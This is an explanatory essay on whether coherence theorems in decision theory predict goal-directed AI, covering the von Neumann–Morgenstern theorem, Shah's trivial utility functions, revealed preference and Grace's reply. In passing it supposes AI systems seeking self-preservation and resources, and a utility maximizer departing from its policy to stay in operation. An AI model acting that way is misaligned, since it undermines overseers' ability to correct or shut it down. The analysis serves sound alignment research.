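# Do coherence arguments still predict anything if every behavior maximizes some utility function?

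## Coherence theorems and the utility function that fits any behavior

Coherence arguments use results from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, to predict how a capable decision maker will behave. They predict that an agent that does not waste the things it values will act as if it had assigned a number to every possible outcome and always chose the option with the highest average number. An agent here is anything that chooses, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. Writers on the risks of advanced AI have used this prediction to reason about machines far more capable than any they could study. Critics reply that it predicts nothing, because any behavior fits some assignment of numbers.

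### The trader who pays to go in circles

Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the better fruit. The trader starts with an apple. A dealer offers a cherry in exchange for the apple and one cent, and the trader accepts. The trader then gives the cherry and a cent for a banana, and the banana and a cent for an apple. The trader has an apple again but three cents less. The dealer can repeat these trades, and a hundred rounds would cost the trader three dollars.

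In this literature, a preference is a ranking of one option above another. The trader's preferences break transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. No set of numbers can represent them, because the apple's number would have to be higher than the banana's, the banana's higher than the cherry's, and the cherry's higher than the apple's. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the same example with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), except that his eater pays for only one swap. The other two are free, and the eater ends up with the original slice and one penny less.

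Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Here the alternative is to keep the apple. The criticism requires few assumptions about the trader's tastes, because any of the six strict rankings of the three fruits would have prevented the loss.

Inconsistent exchange rates do the same damage as circular rankings. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is three fewer apples than she started with and no more oranges. This is a loss only if she values apples, just as the fruit trader has lost something only if the trader values money. Neither example derives that value from logic, and much of the later dispute is about where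 it comes from.

Someone who trades at consistent rates can write all the rates down in a single unit. The result is a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. Suppose an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5, and the agent can swap an apple for a fair coin flip that gives an orange on heads and a plum on tails. The gamble's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the two prizes, (½ × 2) + (½ × 0.5) = 1.25. Since this is more than 1, an expected utility maximizer takes the bet, even though tails would leave it worse off. Yudkowsky's version of the gamble gives three plums on tails. Both prizes are then worth more than the apple, so turning the gamble down is a dominated strategy whatever the probabilities. With a single plum on tails, neither choice dominates the other, so a separate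 argument is needed for weighting prizes by their probabilities.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in 1947. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians, states their theorem for a finite set of outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over those outcomes, such as a 30 percent chance of an apple and a 70 percent chance of a cherry. Getting an apple for certain is also a lottery. The agent ranks the lotteries, and its ranking must satisfy four axioms.

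- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. It never finds them impossible to compare.
- *Transitivity.* If L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- *Continuity.* If M lies between L and N in the ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. Small changes in probability do not cause abrupt reversals.
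- *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. An agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and a cherry to a coin flip between a banana and a cherry.

Any ranking that satisfies all four has a utility function u behind it, in the following sense. For every pair of lotteries L and M, the agent ranks L at least as high as M if and only if

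Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where the sum runs over all outcomes ω, and L(ω) is the probability that L gives to ω. The function is unique up to a change of scale and zero point, in the way that Celsius and Fahrenheit describe one temperature. The converse holds as well: any agent that ranks lotteries by the expectation of some u obeys the axioms.

The proof constructs the utility function from the agent's preferences. Take an agent who likes apples best and cherries least, and give these the utilities 1 and 0. By continuity, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between a certain banana and a gamble that yields an apple with probability p and a cherry otherwise. If p is 0.6, the banana's utility is 0.6. Independence lets us replace the banana with this gamble in any lottery, so every lottery is equivalent to a gamble between an apple and a cherry. The chance of an apple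 in that gamble equals the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance of an apple.

So u summarizes the ranking, and the agent may never compute it. Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. If Robert succeeds, an observer can find a price, perhaps $500,000 per life, such that he bought the options that cost less and rejected those that cost more (setting aside options too large for his budget). Robert may have no such figure in mind and may find it repugnant to put a price on a life.

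The theorem also places no limit on what the outcomes are. They can be fruits, bank balances, or complete trajectories, which are records of everything that happens from the first moment to the last. Levine uses trajectories as his example of an outcome set. The objection to coherence arguments depends on this freedom to choose what counts as an outcome.

### From the theorem to a forecast

The theorem takes the axioms as given. To get from there to a claim about future AI, somebody has to explain why an AI would satisfy them, and this is the work that the fruit trader does. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) sets out the usual inference compactly. Theorems supposedly establish that an agent which nobody can represent as an expected utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. Therefore people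 will be able to represent those agents as expected utility maximizers. (The essay goes on to attack the opening step, chiefly over completeness.)

The middle step does not require perfect coherence. As Yudkowsky grants, perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a very powerful machine might make circular choices somewhere. But if it does so only where avoiding them is too hard for it, human observers are unlikely to notice. The machine would look coherent to them, which is enough for the forecast.

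People worry about machines that pursue goals, and goal-directed behavior requires more than a consistent ranking. It has no agreed formal definition. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, takes it to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. This is close to the ordinary sense, in which a goal-directed system keeps steering toward some result when circumstances change. Such a system has reasons to protect itself and gather resources, since these help with almost any goal. If every expected utility maximizer had goals in this sense, the trader's losses would be the first step in an argument for expecting dangerous AI.

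### A utility function for every policy

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepts the forecast and denies that it has any content. Suppose an observer knows an agent's entire policy, the rule that fixes its action in every situation it could face. A situation here is a history h, the full sequence of observations and actions so far. Shah then defines

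U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

The agent collects 1 at every step by following its policy, and any other course of action collects less, so the policy maximizes U. The same recipe works for any policy, so every policy maximizes some utility function. A function built this way is called a trivial utility function. The vacuity objection is that "it maximizes expected utility" therefore conveys nothing.

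Shah's best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches. In a three-step version, the robot twitches left (L) or right (R) at each step, and a list of random numbers, drawn in advance, drives its motors. The list produces left, right, right. At each step, U assigns 1 to the twitch on the list and 0 to the other. The middle column of the table gives the total for each of the eight possible sequences, and the right-hand column is for a corrected version of U, explained below.

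| Sequence | Total under U | Total under the corrected U |
|---|---|---|
| L R R | 3 | 3 |
| L R L | 2 | 2 |
| L L R | 2 | 1 |
| R R R | 2 | 0 |
| L L L | 1 | 1 |
| R R L | 1 | 0 |
| R L R | 1 | 0 |
| R L L | 0 | 0 |

The robot's own sequence has the highest utility, and no other sequence ties with it. If the random numbers had produced right, left, right, the same recipe would have given that sequence the highest utility, 3, and the same holds for each of the eight possible sequences. Every twitching pattern therefore maximizes some utility function.

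The original formula has a gap, which came up in the comments on Shah's essay. It works in the table because every run lasts exactly three steps. Suppose instead that twitching left at the first step tips the robot off its bench and ends the run. If the robot follows its policy and twitches left, it collects only 1. If it twitches right instead, it gives up that 1 but stays on the bench and collects 1 at each of the two remaining steps, for a total of 2. The policy therefore no longer maximizes U. A maximizer of U would depart from the policy to stay in operation, which is the kind of self-preservation the twitching robot was supposed to lack.

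We can fix this by setting all later utility to 0 as soon as the agent departs from the policy. Twitching right at the first step then gives a total utility of 0, compared with at least 1 for falling off the bench as the policy prescribes. This is also why the right-hand column penalizes early departures more. The argument then holds because, at any step the agent reaches by following its policy, following it again adds at least 1, while departing adds nothing at that step or any later one.

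Shah did not claim the idea was new, and pointed to an earlier version in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). That paper proposed training AI systems on a reward function learned from human feedback, and used the idea to show that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the system behaves as its user intends. The function rewards the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. If H is not empty, the best policy under this reward stays inside it. This version already includes the correction, because a history that has left H earns no reward. Leike and colleagues called the example trivial. Such a function may be far too large for any machine to store or learn, and they went straight on to ask whether a learned model would have the capacity to represent it and whether anyone could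 learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

### Histories and world states

This recipe is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The theorem takes a ranking of lotteries as its input, and a ranking can violate the axioms. But an observer who watches an agent act does not see a ranking of lotteries. In the simplest case, where the world is deterministic and each action leads to one known result, there are no lotteries to rank and the axioms reduce to little more than transitivity. The observer sees the agent bring about one history and pass over the others. As Shah notes, ranking the chosen history above the rejected ones always gives a transitive order.

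The fruit trader can use the same escape. The trader's preferences are circular if we describe the outcomes as fruits, but not if we describe them as histories, because an apple held before any trades and an apple held after three trades belong to different histories. No history repeats, so no sequence of choices can reveal a contradiction. A trivial utility function will rank "went round the circuit and paid three cents" above every alternative, and by that function the trader who looked foolish got the best outcome.

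The claim that every behavior maximizes some utility function relies on assigning utility to histories. Assigning it to world states, which are snapshots of the world at one time, is more restrictive, because a state gets the same utility however the world arrived at it. Suppose a machine can only press, or not press, a button that switches a lamp on and off. The lamp starts off and the machine presses at every step, so over three steps the lamp is on, off and on. If "on" is worth 1 and "off" 0, constant pressing scores a total of 2, while pressing once and then waiting scores 3. If "off" is worth 1 and "on" 0, constant pressing scores 1, while never pressing scores 3. A machine that preferred either state would get there and stay. Constant pressing is optimal only if both states have the same utility, and then every other policy is optimal too.

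The same problem arises for the twitching robot. If its arm returns to rest after each twitch and nothing else changes, all eight sequences pass through identical snapshots, so no function of snapshots can rank one above another. Saying that an agent maximizes utility over world states therefore does rule out some behavior, as long as we exclude the function that scores every state the same. The money trader's choices also count as a mistake again, provided that more money is better than less, because the trader ends up with the original apple and three cents less.

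Whether the theorem constrains behavior depends on how detailed the snapshot is. If the lamp has a counter that records every press, the state of the world after three presses differs from the state after one, and a sufficiently detailed snapshot amounts to a history. The trivial construction then works as before. The theorem rules out some behavior only if we assume that the agent cares about coarser features of the world, such as whether the lamp is lit or how much money is in the purse.

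Shah sees no reason to assume without argument that preferences concern snapshots of the world. He argues that utility functions over snapshots leave out things that matter to people. For example, a runner may care whether she won the race fairly, even though she gets the same medal either way. The theorem also doesn't establish that an AI system's preferences would concern snapshots. A utility function over histories can fit any behavior, so it can't support a prediction, and restricting it to world states adds a premise about what the agent cares about.

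### What Shah concluded

Shah's conclusion is narrower than many summaries suggest. He distinguishes two reasons for expecting AI systems to be goal-directed: that intelligence by itself implies goals, and that humans are particularly likely to build systems that have them. His essay disputes only the first. He argues that we can't infer that an agent has goals just from knowing it is intelligent, without some further empirical fact about the world. Adding that the agent is coherent doesn't help, because everything is coherent with respect to some utility function.

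Besides the twitching robot, he supports his argument with an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, and another that looks up each action in a huge table of random entries. All of them maximize a trivial utility function, but none of them steers toward anything. Nobody can exploit them the way the dealer exploited the trader, because they don't seem to want anything they could lose.

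One could object that these agents are stupid, whereas the forecast was about superintelligent ones. Shah answers that the robot might contain an excellent predictor of the future, including how to bring about various results, that has no influence on its motors. He thinks such a machine is plausibly intelligent, and that anyone who disagrees has made goals part of the definition of intelligence. In that case, he adds, one could ask whether people might build something equally useful that falls outside the definition. The example is strange, but one possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim of entailment. It is not evidence about how often such machines would occur in practice.

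Shah agrees "wholeheartedly" that nobody would build such a system, but he points out that this argument relies on facts about builders, not on the theorem. He also accepts that a system that contains an explicitly written utility function and maximizes its expectation would probably be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to describe goals. A trivial utility function, by contrast, is normally as complicated as the policy it copies.

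Distinguishing goals from utility functions changes how several familiar worries about AI look. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would turn their goals into utility functions and then protect those functions from modification. Shah observes that this argument derives a utility maximizer from a system with goals, so it doesn't show that a utility maximizer must have goals. He also disputes the common fear that a powerful maximizer will cause a catastrophe if its utility function is even slightly wrong. His example is a function that assigns every history a 1 or a 0, and whose only mistake is giving a 1 to one history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. The harm from that mistake is a sore toe. The fear is more reasonable for functions that are wrong about some broad human concern, but those functions already describe goals.

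Shah suggested that people could try to build AI systems that are coherent in the formal sense but not goal-directed, and so avoid the problems that come with goals. He left open whether anyone would succeed, or whether economic and technical pressures would push builders toward goal-directed systems. The debate resumed in 2026, when defenders of the coherence argument objected that training would remove a preference for circular histories long before anyone had to reason about it.

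## Whether the objection would empty other theories too

Defenders of coherence arguments can also attack Shah's construction directly by applying it to other theories. If describing outcomes finely enough makes every agent a utility maximizer, the same method should make every shopper a rational consumer and every moving body a confirmation of Newton's laws. Nobody gives up economics or mechanics on those grounds, so the objection seems to prove too much. The reply can be written out in the following premises.

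1. The vacuity objection works by letting people describe outcomes as finely as they like.
2. The same freedom makes other useful theories fit any data whatever.
3. Those theories are not empty.
4. So a theory that fits everything under free redescription may still have content.

Economics is a good place to start, because economists have worked out exactly which purchases a utility maximizer could not make.

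### Two shopping trips

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears. On Monday, apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and she buys 1 apple and 2 pears. On Tuesday, the prices are reversed, and she buys 2 apples and 1 pear. Each day she buys more of the more expensive fruit.

| Day | Cost of 1 apple and 2 pears | Cost of 2 apples and 1 pear | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $5 | $4 | 1 apple and 2 pears |
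| Tuesday | $4 | $5 | 2 apples and 1 pear |

On Monday she spent $5 when Tuesday's basket would have cost $4. If the shop sells fractions of a fruit, her $5 could have bought 2.5 apples and 1.25 pears, which is more of both than Tuesday's basket contains. So if she always prefers more of each fruit and bought the best basket she could afford, Monday's basket must be worth more to her than Tuesday's. The same reasoning applied to Tuesday's trip implies that Tuesday's basket is worth more to her than Monday's. So no utility function that always values more of each fruit fits both trips.

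Economists call a preference inferred from choices in this way a revealed preference. Buying a basket reveals a preference for it over any other that cost no more at the time, and a strict preference over any that cost less. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the results built on this idea, beginning with a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. Afriat proved that, for any finite list of purchases with the prices at the time of each, some strictly increasing utility function accounts for every purchase if and only if the list contains no cycle. A cycle is a chain of purchases in which each reveals a preference for its basket over the next one, and the last reveals a strict preference for its basket over the first. Our shopper's two trips form the shortest possible cycle.

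The theorem also reduces the test to arithmetic. A list has no cycle exactly when we can find a number u for each purchase, and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × [cost of basket s at t's prices − cost of basket t at t's prices].

Here u(t) is the utility of the basket bought at time t, and λ(t) is the value of an extra dollar at that time. On Monday, Tuesday's basket would have cost our shopper a dollar less than Monday's, so u(Tuesday) ≤ u(Monday) − λ(Monday). On Tuesday, Monday's basket would have cost a dollar less than Tuesday's, so u(Monday) ≤ u(Tuesday) − λ(Tuesday). Adding the two inequalities gives λ(Monday) + λ(Tuesday) ≤ 0, which is impossible when both λ values are positive.

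A shopper who buys more of whichever fruit is cheaper that day passes the test. Suppose she buys 3 apples and 1 pear on Monday, and 1 apple and 3 pears on Tuesday. Each basket costs $5 on its own day and would have cost $7 on the other, so neither purchase reveals a preference over the other basket. Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and the proof of the theorem then supplies a utility function. A basket's utility is its cost at Monday's prices or at Tuesday's prices, whichever is lower, minus 5. The function only has to rank each basket she bought at least as high as anything else she could have afforded that day, whether or not she thinks this way.

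Most of the theorem's content comes from requiring the utility function to be strictly increasing. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without some such restriction utility maximization has no testable implications, because a constant utility function, which describes a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets, fits every list. Requiring the function to be continuous and concave as well adds nothing that a finite set of purchases could refute (concave means, roughly, that a mixture of two baskets is never worse than the average of the two). Any list that a strictly increasing function can explain can also be explained by one with all three properties.

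This means the first premise needs amending. The theory becomes empty if we allow free description, where outcomes can be described however we like, but also if we let the agent be indifferent between all outcomes. Shah's trivial utility function relies only on free description. It ranks some histories above others by treating every history as a separate outcome.

We can do the same for the shopper by dating her goods. Apples on Monday and apples on Tuesday now count as different goods, and so do the pears, which makes four goods in all. She can't buy Tuesday's apples on Monday, so her two trips never compare the same baskets and the contradiction disappears. One utility function that fits is

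U = Monday apples + 2 × Monday pears + 2 × Tuesday apples + Tuesday pears.

More of any good is still better. On Monday no basket costing $5 or less adds more than 5 to U, and hers adds exactly 5. Tuesday works the same way. The weights are simply each day's prices, so the recipe fits any list of purchases that anyone could make. (Her basket ties with others that cost the same, but a curved function would make it the unique best.)

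The second premise is therefore true of consumer theory. Economists do have legitimate uses for dated goods, such as studying how people save, but they then restore a restriction elsewhere. One model in the survey adds up utility over periods and uses the same function in every period. Our shopper's choices are then contradictory again, because a single function would have to rank Monday's basket both above and below Tuesday's.

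### Forces and fields

Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, can be made trivially true in the same way. However a cart moves along a track, we can multiply its mass by its acceleration at each moment and call the product the force on it. The law then holds for the cart and for every other moving thing, even one whose motion is controlled by a list of random numbers. *Basic Force Laws*, a physics course text, explains that if we define force so that the law comes out true, the law becomes a definition and no experiment can test it. In *Whence the Force of F = ma?*, the physicist Frank Wilczek (2004) recalls that he came to mechanics from mathematics expecting an algorithm and found something more like a culture. Hezfound the law oddly insubstantial for something so central to the subject.

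Much of that culture consists of claims about which forces occur. If a spring pulls the cart, the force is proportional to how far the spring is stretched. A cart 2 centimeters from its resting point must then accelerate twice as fast as it does at 1 centimeter, and a measurement could show that it doesn't. *Basic Force Laws* quotes Richard Feynman to explain that F = ma has content because the force must have "independent properties" in addition to satisfying the formula.

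*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) draws a more elaborate comparison, with electric fields. With the right arrangement of positive and negative charges, one could in principle produce any electric field, so we can't rule out a field by looking at it. In a vacuum, however, far fewer fields are possible, and we can rule some out by looking at them.

A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose the field points along a line and varies only along that line. The density of charge at each point is then proportional to how quickly the field's strength changes there. A field that rises from 3 units to 5 and then falls to 4 is perfectly possible, provided that positive charge sits where it rises and negative charge where it falls. Where there is no charge, the strength can't change at all, and a field of 3 units at one end of an empty stretch must be 3 units at the other. (In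 three dimensions, charges at rest can't produce a field that circulates, so "any field" is slightly too generous. The contrast survives.)

In the comparison, the agent's behavior corresponds to the field, and the things it directly cares about correspond to the charges. If the agent cares about each of its own movements, there is a charge at every point, and any behavior is possible. Wentworth and Lorell grant this, but they claim that coherence has always been about maximizing utility over some specific stuff, rather than over anything at all. It constrains what an agent does at a distance from that stuff, as when the agent acts now for the sake of a later result. They support the claim with a small theorem about agents that care only about a final state.

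The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the existence of trivial utility functions settles the matter, but it depends on knowing where the charges are, since we can't apply the vacuum equations otherwise. A commenter on the essay pressed this point by arguing that any system can be described as an optimizer. We look at the system's long-range effects on some distant region, then choose a way of encoding the world that gives exactly those effects the shortest description. Relative to that encoding, the system has been optimizing the distant region all along. Shah's robot, for instance, stirs the air as it twitches, so we could say it aims to put tomorrow's air molecules exactly where its twitches will put them.

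A reply in the same discussion was that the theorem needs no list of valued resources, only a notion of space and time. That assumption is weaker and fairly natural, but it only lets us identify which parts of the world are far away, not which features of those parts the agent may care about. The example of the robot and the air depends on leaving those features unspecified. To rule it out, someone has to say in advance that the lamp in the next room counts as an outcome and the exact position of every air molecule doesn't.

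### Maurice stays at home

Philosophers of decision theory were arguing about this freedom long before Shah. Their standard example comes from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if he has to choose between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences are circular, like the fruit trader's, but his reasons are understandable.

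The usual way to defend Maurice is to split "home" into two outcomes. Staying at home after turning down Rome is pleasant, while staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly. He ranks the pleasant stay first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then the cowardly stay, so his preferences no longer form a circle. Philosophers call this fine individuation, or reindividuation, of outcomes.

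Unfortunately, the repair works for everybody. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) gives the example of Herb, an investor whose only objective is a higher return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, merely because he hates certain pairings. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb is consistent too. The same move works on any circle of preferences, so transitivity no longer rules anything out.

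Broome concluded that there must be a limit on which differences count. On his principle, two outcomes are distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is such a difference, since it makes an evening at home worse, but a bare dislike of seeing Fiat next to Volkswagen presumably isn't. The limit restores content to transitivity. Broome also meant it to count against the view, associated with David Hume, that no preference is irrational in itself and only combinations of preferences can be. As Mamou (2018) reconstructs the argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, followers of Hume can't accept the limit, because it forbids particular preferences, but without it they have to accept every pattern of choice as rational.

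The limit is also hard to apply. Filipović imagines a version of Maurice who would spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To tell whether feeling silly makes the evening a different outcome, we would already have to know whether it is reasonable for him to care, and the principle was supposed to help us decide that.

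In *Rational preference*, James Dreier (1996) tries to keep transitivity meaningful without telling anyone what to care about. A later comment under Shah's essay credits this article with basically all of the essay's technical content. Dreier accepts that nobody could reveal circular preferences through behavior, so he proposes asking about choices that could never arise. For example, would Maurice prefer mountaineering, or staying home when the alternative was Rome? If he ranks home above Rome and Rome above the mountains, consistency requires him to prefer staying home. No one can offer him that choice, because once mountaineering is on offer, Rome is no longer the alternative. But he can consider the question, and his answer might show that his preferences are inconsistent.

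Filipović thinks the test is too lenient, since Herb could give all the right answers and still choose in a cycle. The test has a more serious drawback for predicting behavior, because by design it makes transitivity constrain only an agent's hypothetical attitudes, which an observer can't check by watching what the agent chooses.

Mamou instead holds that decision theory assumes the description of a choice includes everything relevant to the agent. Whether the description is right is a question for some other theory. This removes the threat of emptiness from decision theory, but judging the description is the hard part, and anyone who wants to predict an agent's behavior will need that other theory as well.

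Broome's principle limits what a rational agent may care about, but the AI forecast depends on what a machine will care about. For the twitching robot, the principle might well imply that twitching left and twitching right are the same outcome, which would rule out the trivial utility function as an account of rational preference. But it gives no reason to think that machines will have only the preferences it allows.

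### Who fixes the description

The third premise holds for consumer theory and mechanics as people practice them, but not for the versions that the second premise describes. If we can date goods however we like, or define force as whatever makes the law true, nothing could count against either theory. The psychologist Amos Tversky made the same point about decision theory in 1975, warning that without constraints on interpretation the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints" (quoted in Baccelli and Mongin 2021, *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*).

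Tversky was discussing a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. The first choice is between 100 million francs for certain and a lottery with a 10 percent chance of 500 million, an 89 percent chance of 100 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 percent chance of 100 million and a 10 percent chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise. Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain money in the first case and the chance of 500 million in the second. No expected utility maximizer with a utility function over amounts of money can do both. The first choice requires

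0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0),

and the second requires the reverse.

One can remove the contradiction and rescue the theory by treating "winning nothing" as two different outcomes. People bitterly regret winning nothing if they turned down a certain fortune, but not if the odds were always long. Howard Raiffa, who had described this rescue in 1968 without endorsing it, complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero".

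Baccelli and Mongin then pointed out that the rescue applies regret selectively. Someone who takes the certain 100 million would also have cause for regret on learning that the lottery would have paid 500 million, yet the redescription leaves that outcome unchanged. Baccelli and Mongin replaced the informal label with the mathematical theories of regret and disappointment that decision theorists have developed. They found that a theory of this kind can keep the threatened axiom or reproduce Allais's pair of choices, but not both. The rescue had worked only because regret could be added to whichever outcomes would preserve the axiom.

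The proves-too-much argument relies on the same ambiguity. "Consumer theory" means the bare formula in its second premise and the formula plus a fixed list of goods in its third. The conclusion holds if we read it as a claim about formulas, because a formula that can fit everything when we redescribe things freely can still be useful once someone has fixed the description. Shah denied only that the formula alone yields a prediction, and the examples from economics and physics support him.

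Physicists can measure how far a spring has stretched before they look at how the cart moves, and economists can take the goods from a price list before they see what the shopper buys. The abstract argument about AI specifies nothing comparable in advance, because it concerns machines that nobody has built and assumes only that they will be capable and won't waste what they value.

Even in economics, the list is a substantial assumption, and sometimes a false one. Someone who takes the apple may have wanted to leave the banana for a friend. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses this example in *Objects of revealed preference* to argue that when economists let people care only about bundles of commodities, the resulting utility functions often misrepresent people's values. But if we describe options finely enough to avoid prejudging what people care about, no option ever turns up twice, and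 we can no longer infer preferences from choices. Schwarz knows of no good solution. The problem is unlikely to be easier for an unfamiliar kind of machine than for people, whose concerns we mostly share.

Shah agreed that coherence theorems have content in cases like a bacterium that has limited resources and must swim to find food, where the necessary assumptions are often easy and obvious. He objected to reasoning about an AI system when we know only that it is intelligent. Wentworth and Lorell come close to agreeing with him. They think people who complain that everything maximizes some utility function usually don't understand what coherence means, but they exempt Shah, who by his own account knew that the line was misleading in isolation and used it to make a different point.

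### The same charge against the coherence argument

Shah also objects that his opponents' argument proves too much. They argue that a superintelligent system will look to us like an expected utility maximizer, and that expected utility maximizers with even slightly wrong utility functions are catastrophic. If every behavior maximizes some utility function, this reasoning suggests that every behavior leads to catastrophe, including a robot's twitching. Since that is absurd, "expected utility maximizer" must mean something narrower in the claim about danger than in the claim about coherence.

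A defender can reply that the worry was always about machines that maximize something recognizable, such as money or control over territory, and not about trivial utility functions. This is a fair reading of what the writers had in mind, but they still need an argument that a superintelligence would have a utility function of that recognizable kind. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* pointed out this gap, while granting that maximizers do look frightening if we consider only utility functions over the kinds of things people think about.

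Shah also illustrates the gap with a deterministic universe in which an AI system can perfectly predict the results of each of its actions. If powerful AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But that universe has no gambles, so the theorem requires little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes. A system can easily meet that requirement whether it ranks human survival first or last.

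## Behavior that is possible and behavior that is likely

Shah's examples show that a coherent machine could twitch forever, or could rank human survival last. Anyone making a forecast also needs to know how likely such machines are. Grace built her 2021 reply to Shah on this difference between possible and likely behavior. She accepts his construction but denies that coherence therefore tells us nothing about what to expect.

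### A hypothesis that rules nothing out

A hypothesis can predict a good deal even if it rules nothing out. Suppose we toss a fair coin 100 times. Every sequence of heads and tails, including 100 heads in a row, is possible and has the same probability, (1/2)^100. We can still be about 96 percent confident of getting between 40 and 60 heads, because about 96 percent of the sequences have that many.

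Grace likewise points out that Shah's argument about coherence concerns logical implication, whereas a forecast depends on changes in probability. Coherence can support a forecast without ruling out twitching, as long as it makes some behaviors more likely than they would otherwise be.

On its own, this doesn't answer the vacuity objection. Learning that a coin is fair is informative because it could have been biased. But if every agent counts as coherent, learning that a particular agent is coherent shouldn't change our expectations at all. Grace responds that coherence depends on how an agent's behavior fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can rationalize that behavior. An agent can fail this test, so learning that it passes can be informative.

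### The gym membership and the parked cars

Her most detailed example is a program called Assistant-Bot, which shops for its owner. It offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, then agrees to pay $7 for a version that adds morning classes. It then gives up the mornings by accepting a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for something no better than the $5 membership.

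An observer could explain Assistant-Bot's three actions as coherent by saying that it wanted exactly that sequence, likes agreeing to things, or would rather keep talking to the salesperson than end the conversation. But these explanations describe a different program if Assistant-Bot actually wants its owner to have money and a membership, preferably a better one, and weighs these wants differently from one comparison to the next. In that case it is giving away money for nothing by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change.

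Two agents that have behaved identically so far can therefore behave differently later. Grace illustrates this with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and each blocks the other's outing. We expect the second couple to settle their disagreement eventually and drive off. Similarly, if a robot twitches because conflicting urges keep interrupting one another, and it can notice and correct this, the twitching will probably stop, even though a trivial utility function fits every twitch so far.

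### What the pressure could change

Grace describes this reason to change as a force for coherence. It could act through the agent itself, through the designers and training processes that produce agents, or through competition between agents. She analyzes only the first route and expects the others to be similar.

Even an agent that could reform itself might not do so. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary that Grace wrote for the research group soon afterward, lists the conditions for reform. The agent must detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if the inconsistency lies in a logical relation among all its preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention. The agent must be able to alter its preferences, and it must take the loss as a reason to do so. The fruit trader who has lost three cents could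 instead reason that each swap was an improvement, so the round trip must have been one too. Grace admits that it isn't clear whether a truly inconsistent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

The trader also has an easier fix than making its tastes consistent. A rule such as "never take back a fruit I have traded away" stops the dealer after two swaps and leaves the circular preferences in place. A commenter on Grace's essay made the general point that an agent might fix the particular weakness that is costing it money, and then face little pressure to become more coherent.

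If the agent does reform, Grace expects it to end up much like its former self but less conflicted. She imagines a creature that is indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from 10 to 15. A dealer could sell it a red ball for 15 blue balls and buy it back for 10, leaving it with five fewer blue balls. The creature could fix this by settling on a single price, such as 12. It could also come to want one exact sequence of trades, or to want to ride a dolphin, and either would be just as coherent. But it would be odd for a creature that started out wanting balls to end up with either of those desires.

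Grace also expects reform to reduce waste. Two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat won't get far in either direction. If an agent keeps roughly the same concerns and wastes less effort, it will pursue those concerns more forcefully, so it becomes more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. She therefore thinks reform will rarely produce anything like the twitching robot, especially since AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about money, points or clicks.

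That expectation about starting points matters because an agent that begins with strange but consistent preferences can keep them. Grace concedes that a creature that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days is under no internal pressure to change, because it isn't inconsistent.

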